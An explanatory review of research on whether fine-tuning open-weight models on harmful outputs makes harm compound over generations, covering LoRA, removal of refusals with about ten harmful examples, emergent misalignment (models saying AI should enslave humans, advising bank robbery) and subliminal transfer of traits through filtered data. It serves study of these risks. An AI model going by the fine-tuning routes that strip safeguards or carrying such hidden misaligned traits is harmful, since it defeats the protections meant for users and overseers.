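# Retraining open-weight AI models on harmful outputs, and whether the harm compounds across generations

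## What is the feedback loop, and what must happen for it to run?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware, and the developer has no control over the copies. Someone with a copy can have it write abusive text or answer dangerous requests, train a second model on the results, and publish that model for the next person to use in the same way. A small amount of harmful material could grow into a large problem, without anyone adding more, if each round of this cycle made the next model more harmful. Rounds that only copied the existing harm would still spread it, but that problem would call for different remedies.

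A large language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Training sets their values. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and replace the model overnight. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up this control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a private model later but cannot close an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found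 that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users can trivially switch off a content filter shipped with an open model, so the only safeguards that remain are those in the weights, which further training changes.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, typically prompts paired with the wanted answers. A training program adjusts the weights until the model assigns those answers a higher probability. The procedure is the same whether the answers are harmless or harmful. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the resulting model takes up as much storage as the original.

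Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper kind, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is a small number. The adapted model then uses

W = W₀ + BA

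B starts at zero, so the add-on has no effect until training begins. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. For all of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can keep the add-on separate and swap it for another, or permanently add BA to W₀ and share the result as an ordinary model, which someone else can then fine-tune again.

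### The four steps and what would break them

One turn of the loop, or one generation, runs as follows:

1. A model produces harmful output.
2. Someone selects some of that output and shares it.
3. Someone trains a model on it.
4. Someone publishes the trained model, and other people use it.

The loop closes when the model from step 4 supplies the output for a new step 1.

Production breaks down if the model refuses to produce the harmful material or is unable to. Safety training teaches models to refuse, but it is fragile. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, drew harmful behaviour from models that were relatively safe as released. Inability is harder to undo. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, and the studies that Casper and colleagues review suggest that this gives lasting protection when it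 covers whole fields of science or engineering. It does not seem to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, which is unsurprising, since insults require no specialist knowledge.

Selection fails if nobody keeps the harmful output, or if whoever assembles the training set screens it out. But screening may miss harm that isn't visible in the text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

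A lack of computing power or expertise can stop the training step. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial amounts of both to fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Smaller models are much easier to fine-tune. Diluting the harmful examples with good ones can also keep training from producing a broadly misaligned model. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work in which broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples, and a short later round of training on good examples notably reduced it. Developers can also try to make the weights themselves resist retraining, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so resistance can only make retraining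 harder.

A hosting platform can interrupt publication by refusing the model, but copies already downloaded stay in use. One successful upload may be enough, because a single modification can put a compromised model in front of many users, as Tse and colleagues note. The channels for distributing modified models are already well established. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models, mostly with no harmful purpose. Even if thousands of people download the new model and chat with it, the loop continues only if somebody collects its output and trains on it.

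### Three kinds of harm and how researchers measure them

"Toxic", "unsafe" and "misaligned" describe separate properties, though discussions of altered models often use the words interchangeably. Training can increase one of these properties without changing the others.

Toxic language is text that is hateful, threatening, abusive or sexually degrading, whatever the user asked for. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for measuring it. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. A model received the first half and wrote 25 short continuations. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, then scored each continuation between 0 and 1. The paper reported the average of the highest score in each batch of 25, and the share of openings for which at least one continuation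 reached 0.5. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that share was 0.88 for toxic openings and 0.48 for harmless ones. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce the second figure, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's text was toxic.

The same paper contains an early test of step 3 on its own. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, and the share for harmless openings rose from 0.48 to 0.77. Training on non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 0.23. Both sets of documents came from the web of the time, not from a model, so the result concerns toxic text in general.

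There is some reason to doubt Perspective's scores, especially for machine-written text, which is the kind that matters here. When Gehman and colleagues checked samples by hand, their judgments matched Perspective's on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's passages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and lists more faults. Perspective scores a text without its context, so it flags slurs that a group has reclaimed and misses hate that relies on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

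Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without announcing every change, which may be the classifier's worst fault for an experiment that runs over several generations. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) examined how this affected published results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. According to Hartmann and colleagues' account of that work, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Researchers who scored their first generation before such an update and their fifth after it would see a decline that had nothing to do with the models. They need to score all generations together, with one fixed version of the classifier. Jigsaw is also shutting Perspective down, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December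 31, 2026 as the last day.

Hartmann and colleagues also object to using the same classifier to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. This would be a serious problem in a feedback loop, because whatever the classifier missed at step 2 would pass into the next model and then not be counted when that model was graded.

Harmful compliance means carrying out a dangerous request that a safety-trained model would refuse. Researchers measure it by sending a model a set of such requests and using a second language model to judge what share it fulfils. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which the judge labels each answer a refusal, a deflection or compliance, and counts partial help as compliance even when it comes with disclaimers. Two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from a group of mostly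 LoRA fine-tunes. Agreement fell to 93.3% on a set of full fine-tunes, whose answers were less fluent.

Counting refusals alone is no substitute for checking whether a model complies with harmful prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.16%. The paper also found that verdicts on harmful compliance varied substantially with the choice of judge, so the near-perfect agreement above may not carry over to other test sets.

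Broad misalignment means harmful aims or advice across topics unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no comment, then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, some asserting that AI should enslave humans, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Other models, which the team had fine-tuned to stop refusing, complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. This is good evidence that broad misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are distinct, since each appeared without the other.

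Broad misalignment is also less consistent than its publicity suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. A single score can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. It replaced the handful of open questions with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including toxic content, and compared each fine-tuned model with its starting point and with a control trained on the same prompts but good answers. It also measured coherence and general ability, because a damaged model can look like a malicious one. That check becomes essential over repeated rounds, because models trained repeatedly on model-made data tend to lose quality and variety, an effect known as model collapse.

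### Transfer, persistence and amplification

Suppose a model gives toxic answers to 4% of a fixed set of test prompts. Someone fine-tunes it on abusive posts written by people, and the rate rises to 20%. After that, each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. The table shows three hypothetical ways the rate could change.

| | 1st altered model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
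| Transfer that fades | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Persistence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Amplification | 20% | 28% | 40% | 58% | 85% |

Transfer means that the trait passes to the next model to any degree. It happens in every row of the table, since the second altered model is always above the original 4%. Persistence means that the trait stays level over the generations, as in the middle row, where the excess over 4% stays constant. Amplification means that the trait grows, as in the bottom row, where the excess grows by half with each generation. In the top row, the trait transfers, but the excess halves with each generation.

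People supplied the abusive posts, so the jump from 4% to 20% is not amplification. An experiment with only one round of model-generated data also provides little evidence about the long run, because a rise or fall in one generation may not continue.

The loop is self-reinforcing only under amplification, where each model's output is enough to make the next one worse without new harmful material from outside. If transfer fades, the harm falls back towards its old level unless somebody keeps adding new material. If the harm persists at the same level, copies may multiply and increase the total harm to the public, but a person who downloads the fifth model gets nothing worse than they would have got from the first. Selection makes these cases a little harder to tell apart. If people keep only the most abusive tenth of the output in each generation, the rate of harmful output may well rise,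 but the rise could end when they stop selecting.

### Where each generation starts, and whether anyone intends it

In restarted training, every generation starts from the original model's weights, so harm can reach the new model only through the data. This resembles people training clean copies of a model on a set of harmful outputs that is in circulation. In continued training, each generation starts from the previous one's weights, so it inherits what that model learned and then trains on more harmful outputs. This is closer to what happens when someone downloads a derivative, fine-tunes it and republishes it.

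Under continued training, a fifth-generation model has been through five rounds of training, and five rounds on a fixed harmful dataset might have left it just as bad. Betley and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single run. As they trained an open coding model on insecure code, the probability it assigned to misaligned choices kept rising, though the data didn't change. So a rise in harmful behavior under continued training is evidence for the loop only if it exceeds what the same amount of training on fixed data would produce.

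The loop could also run by accident, without anyone who wants a harmful model or knows what the training data contain. People post an altered model's output online, a crawler collects it, and a developer unknowingly trains on it. Gehman and colleagues found non-negligible amounts of toxic text in the web collection behind GPT-2 and in an open replica of it, so toxic text does reach training data this way. An accidental loop should be weaker than a deliberate one, because the harmful text makes up a small share of a very large corpus and the developer usually adds safety training afterwards. It would also be harder to detect. Tse and colleagues note that people who run open models locally can leave out or strip the markers that identify text as machine-made. Developers also disclose less about their training data than they used to. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training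 data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

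## How much does one round of training on harmful outputs change a model?

The most direct test of a single round involves GPT-2, a model with no safety training. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) describes training a deliberately toxic model to help detoxify an ordinary one. Instead of collecting toxic documents, the researchers generated about 130,000 by having GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 of the most toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts under many sampling settings. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on those documents. When the retrained model wrote stories from ordinary prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", its text had an average Perspective score of 0.592.

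The paper gives 0.133 as the average for WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, but web pages are a poor baseline for stories. GPT-2 Large is a better one, averaging about 0.21 on the same story prompts without retraining. However, it is larger than the toxic model, and its settings allowed only the 10 to 40 most likely next words. The toxic model could pick any word, which tends to raise scores on story prompts. My best estimate is a rise from somewhat over 0.2 to about 0.6.

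Before this training, GPT-2 wrote such text mostly when given a toxic opening. GPT-2 Large averaged 0.47 to 0.49 on those openings under the same three settings. After training, GPT-2 Small wrote such text by default, scoring higher on harmless story prompts than GPT-2 Large had on toxic openings.

Xu and colleagues then used the toxic model to steer the original GPT-2 Large away from toxicity. At each step, the program took GPT-2 Large's 10 most likely next words and favoured those to which the toxic model assigned the lowest probabilities. The average score fell from 0.216 to 0.140 on story prompts and from 0.492 to 0.261 on toxic openings. Favouring the words with the highest probabilities under the toxic model instead raised the scores to 0.240 and 0.580. This suggests that the training had taught GPT-2 Small something fairly specific about toxic wording, since a model that was merely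 damaged would have been useless for steering.

### Ten examples can remove most refusals

Models can lose their safety training very quickly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

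| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The harmful examples came from an existing collection of adversarial conversations, not from the model's own output. The experiment still shows that the training step needs little data and that the effect saturates. Llama-2 reached 80.3% with 50 examples. Increasing the number to 100 added nothing, and training for more passes over those 100 made little difference. A second generation could hardly be much more compliant than this, even if the loop were self-reinforcing. Its answers might still become more detailed or more dangerous, but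 a compliance rate would be a poor way to detect that.

Most of the harmful answers also didn't look toxic. Of the 100 that Qi and colleagues used for training, Perspective flagged 17 and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21. Dangerous instructions can be polite, so screening training data for abusive language would miss most of them. Another set of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful, and none of the tools, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged any of them. Training on that set still raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

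Somewhat newer models don't appear to be more resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, first tested models without one. After training on ten harmful examples, Google's Gemma-2-2B gave in to more than 70% of the attacks on each of three benchmarks. Refusals collapsed similarly in Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so a larger model was not obviously safer.

### Harmless data can bring toxicity back

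Alpaca and Dolly contain no examples meant to teach harm, yet training on either made models more compliant. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested whether such training also makes models' language more toxic. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft for one pass over Dolly's 15,000 examples, on hardware that Google offers through a web browser. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and a hate-speech classifier labelled the continuations. Because the prompts were so hostile, the rates below are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to everyday use.

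| Model | As pre-trained | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. Llama-2-7B's toxicity fell slightly, but this was not a credible difference. The Gemma models, which started out least toxic, changed the most.

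Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety tuning, in which case its toxicity should drift back towards the pre-trained rate. Or it may pick up the habits of the new data, so different models should end up at similar rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit the first explanation well, since both ended just below their pre-trained rates, but Gemma-2B rose well above its own. The final rates are also closer together than the rates before training on Dolly, as the second explanation would predict. Six models and one dataset aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters for repeated retraining because forgetting would tend to raise toxicity only to the pre-trained rate, so harm beyond that level would need another source.

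Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared. One uncensored derivative of Llama-2-7B had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, up from 6.3%. In a derivative of Gemma-2-2B with its refusals removed, the rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%, so removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model abusive. None of the shared models came with published safety results, so users couldn't tell which kind they had downloaded.

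Other work finds similar damage from Dolly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of a Mistral model's answers to harmful requests, counting only the requests it fulfilled. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.20 to 0.22 for two Qwen2.5 models after one pass, and describes these as substantial increases. Any experiment on the loop therefore needs harmless data as the control, because if a model becomes more harmful after training on toxic output, some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

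### Narrow bad data, broad misbehaviour

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues had a stranger result than lost refusals, because the model talked about ruling the world and harming users when its training data contained nothing about either. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when the team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This is good evidence that the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, which also seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever is giving it.

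The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. The 20% rate for GPT-4o came from eight questions the team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never received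 safety training became about as misaligned as the standard one, so the effect can't simply be the loss of that training.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after the bad training and picked out the 1,000 patterns, from 2.1 million, that had become most active. Then they strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Ten had a strong effect. Strengthening the most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona", could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

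One explanation for why narrow bad data makes a model broadly misaligned is that the model already has some representation of malicious characters from its original training, and the data makes it more active. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this. Many models became broadly misaligned when they were rewarded for their own bad answers, without seeing any written by someone else. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites other work that found similar internal directions in separately fine-tuned models. But Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads so far, and the competing accounts rest on different models and data.

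Wang and colleagues found that training on bad answers written by a model reliably caused broad misalignment. Human-written data did so only when the retrained model had also become slightly incoherent, or when the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on model output may therefore have a stronger effect than training on ordinary human text, although the human datasets probably differed in other ways too. They also found that the effect was easy to reverse, with about 200 good examples fully suppressing the misalignment from insecure code.

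That recovery may be less impressive than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered almost at once, but attributes most of this to the good and bad answers differing in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied.

Replications have produced very different results, and model size seems to be part of the reason. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two open models with a consistent effect were DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen3.5-397B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025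 study by Dickson as a limit on the phenomenon. That study found misalignment rates well under 1% in open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

The effect also depends on the training data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 datasets. The average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was 0% after training on insecure code and 18% after training on incorrect financial advice. So a small model that stays aligned after training on insecure code may still be vulnerable to other material. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which bad medical, financial or sports advice misaligned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and in which a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause misalignment.

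The separate score that Domingues and colleagues give for abusive and toxic content is

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer has become abusive. Averaged over the training sets, the shift was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, and between 0.16 and 0.19 for four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The two newest models barely moved, with 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.00 for Qwen3.8-27B.

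New models may still be vulnerable. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA add-on left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, which may be why the training affected it less. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its high score may reflect damage. Each result comes from a single training run.

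### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, a close reader could at least in principle have found something wrong with the training data, apart from the harmless instruction sets. That was not true of the number sequences used in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Cloud and colleagues call this hidden transmission of traits subliminal learning.

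*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment, which uses two copies of one model. The researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. The second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat" more frequently than it did before training.

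Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix describing how each weight affects each output. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η, then changes the student's weights by

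Δ = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply by δ:

δ · Δ = η × average of |J(x)δ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are just lists of numbers. This doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire the trait. The argument also fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because its J(x) is then a different matrix and the expression is no longer a squared length. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains less formally that the student can recover the trait from the pattern in the data only if its network connects the two in the same way as the teacher's.

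Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer does not require a shared base model. It had seemed to, because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of number-sequence experiments on small open models and counted a success when the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. With two copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical success raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% succeeded and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

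Transfer between unrelated models does occur through numbers, but it is usually tiny. A shared base had a less clear advantage in a second set of experiments, in which the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities. Anyone with an open model's weights can compute those probabilities, but someone who only collects its text from the internet can't.

This matters for open-weight models because many derivatives descend from the same few originals. Someone who fine-tunes one Llama derivative on another's output, or who restarts from the original Llama each time, unintentionally sets up the pairing in which hidden transfer is strongest. Filtering out the visibly harmful text would help, but might not remove everything.

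It is hard to say how much would get through, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights of a Qwen model. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, and in 12.9% without the instructions, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper probably overstates the role of LoRA. The signal may be concentrated in a few places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different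 next words or digits, and that leaving those positions out of the training removes most of it.

There is some evidence that harmful traits can pass between models, as harmless animal preferences do. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained software agents on filtered records of an unsafe agent's work. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and ended 20.0 points above a control in another. Results varied widely between training runs. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that weakened safety can pass between models through data that seems benign. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed from teacher to student even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it.

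Ordinary prose may carry traits further than lists of numbers do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which positive or negative sentiment about a subject passed between different model families through a standard set of instructions and answers, even after the whole dataset was paraphrased. The models didn't need a common ancestor, and the dataset was closer to what people share than lists of numbers are.

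For openly toxic output, hidden signals are probably a minor addition, since the student can learn the abuse directly from the words.

### Is the student worse than its teacher?

Most of these studies compare a model before and after training. That is enough to show that harmful behavior transfers, provided a control model was trained on similar harmless data. To show amplification, a study must compare the student with the teacher that wrote its data, on the same test, and repeat the comparison for the next generation.

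Xu and colleagues' experiment comes close to supplying the first of these. On story prompts, the student scored 0.592 and its teacher about 0.21, so the student was much worse. But Xu and colleagues deliberately chose extremely toxic openings for the teacher to respond to when it wrote the training data, so the jump reflects their choice of prompts at least as much as anything the models did.

Suppose someone had run a second round with the toxic GPT-2 as the teacher. If it wrote from ordinary story prompts, the new training set would average about 0.59, and a student that copied it perfectly would score the same, so the toxicity would persist without compounding. Feeding the teacher toxic openings again might push the average higher, but someone would have to keep doing so, as with selection.

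A model doesn't copy its training text perfectly, and the errors could make its outputs more or less toxic than that text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-2 spreads its probability more evenly over words than its training text does, which makes rare words more common. Toxic words are rare in WebText, and they suggest this is why GPT-2's stories scored higher for toxicity than the pages it learned from. Toxic words aren't rare in a corpus of 130,000 toxic documents, so the same error would tend to make them less common there, and a second generation could be less toxic than the first.

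## When should harm grow from one generation to the next, in theory?

If each model copies the previous one perfectly, harm stays at the same level, as in the hypothetical second round with GPT-2. Harm grows only if the copying errors tend to increase it or somebody chooses which outputs the next model learns from.

### Random errors and model collapse

The simplest copying error is random sampling error. If 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 10 toxic ones, but it could easily contain 7 or 13, and the next model starts from that number. These errors cancel out on average, so the mean toxicity across many chains of models stays at 1%. But a chain that reaches zero stays there, because a model that only copies its training data can't produce toxic outputs if that data contains none. Toxicity would eventually die out in 99 chains out of 100 and reach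 100% of outputs in the other one. A chain would take a little over 100 generations on average to reach either end, and longer with larger samples, so this drift hardly matters over five or ten generations.

The loss of rare material is also a large part of model collapse. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises the research on it. Shumailov and colleagues showed that training indiscriminately on model output can cause irreversible defects, as the rarest kinds of data disappear. Other teams found that training can stay stable if the training data still include enough human data, or if synthetic data accumulate alongside the human data instead of replacing them.

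Collapse has no particular tendency to increase harm, because it removes rare outputs first, whether or not they are harmful. Toxic text is rare in an ordinary model, so it would be among the first things lost. In a model trained to be abusive, polite answers would be rare, and losing them would make the model slightly more abusive.

### A ceiling on errors that lean one way

Errors that consistently favour toxicity are more serious, because they add up. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on the total. Their loop starts with a human-made dataset. Each round adds m new human examples and k examples from the latest model, and then a new model trains from scratch on everything collected so far. Suppose that a model's rate of toxic output never differs from the rate in its training data by more than δ. Then every later model stays within

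(m + k)/m × δ

of the original human rate.

To derive the formula, suppose the training data have drifted to D above the human rate. The next model can then be at most D + δ above that rate. It supplies k/(m + k) of the new examples, and the human examples have no excess, so the new batch is at most k/(m + k) × (D + δ) above the human rate. The drift stops when this equals D, which gives D = kδ/m. The model trained on those data can add another δ, for a total of (m + k)/m × δ.

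If 80% of the new examples come from the model, k is four times m and the limit is 5δ. If δ is 1 percentage point, a human rate of 4% could rise to 9% at most, however long the loop ran. If half the new examples come from the model, the limit is 2δ. Without new human examples, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends heavily on how people sample outputs from the model. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in healthcare, where nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chose the most likely label would label every woman a nurse. A model that chose labels at random, in the proportions it had learned, would choose "nurse" two-thirds of the time and preserve that ratio.

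A real case of this occurred in a task where a model labels the people in photographs. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model labelled people "female" 90% of the time. That made δ about 20 points and put the limit above 100%, so it did not constrain the share labelled "female". When 80% of the labels were model-made, that share reached 97% after 16 rounds. In another test, on pictures of animals and vehicles, the first model matched the proportions much more accurately, and the share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds.

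If a mostly harmless text model always picks the most likely continuation, retraining on its outputs should make it even more harmless, because toxic continuations are rarely the most likely. The same process could remove the remaining polite answers from a model that is already abusive. In Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment, toxicity didn't rise with any of the sampling methods they used.

The proof requires the same distribution of prompts in every round. Anyone trying to produce toxic text can easily break that condition, as Xu and colleagues did with their toxic openings.

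### Iterated learning

Taori and Hashimoto's bound limits the size of a bias but doesn't predict its direction. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, does predict the direction. Cognitive scientists developed the theory to explain how human languages change.

In the mathematical version, each learner starts with a prior, P₀(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it updates by Bayes' rule:

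P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P₀(h)

Each learner starts with the same prior, updates it on the previous learner's data, then picks a hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If learners pick at random according to their updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts. So if the prior gives an abusive style of writing a probability of 10%, a learner far down the chain will write abusively about one time in ten, whatever data the first learner saw.

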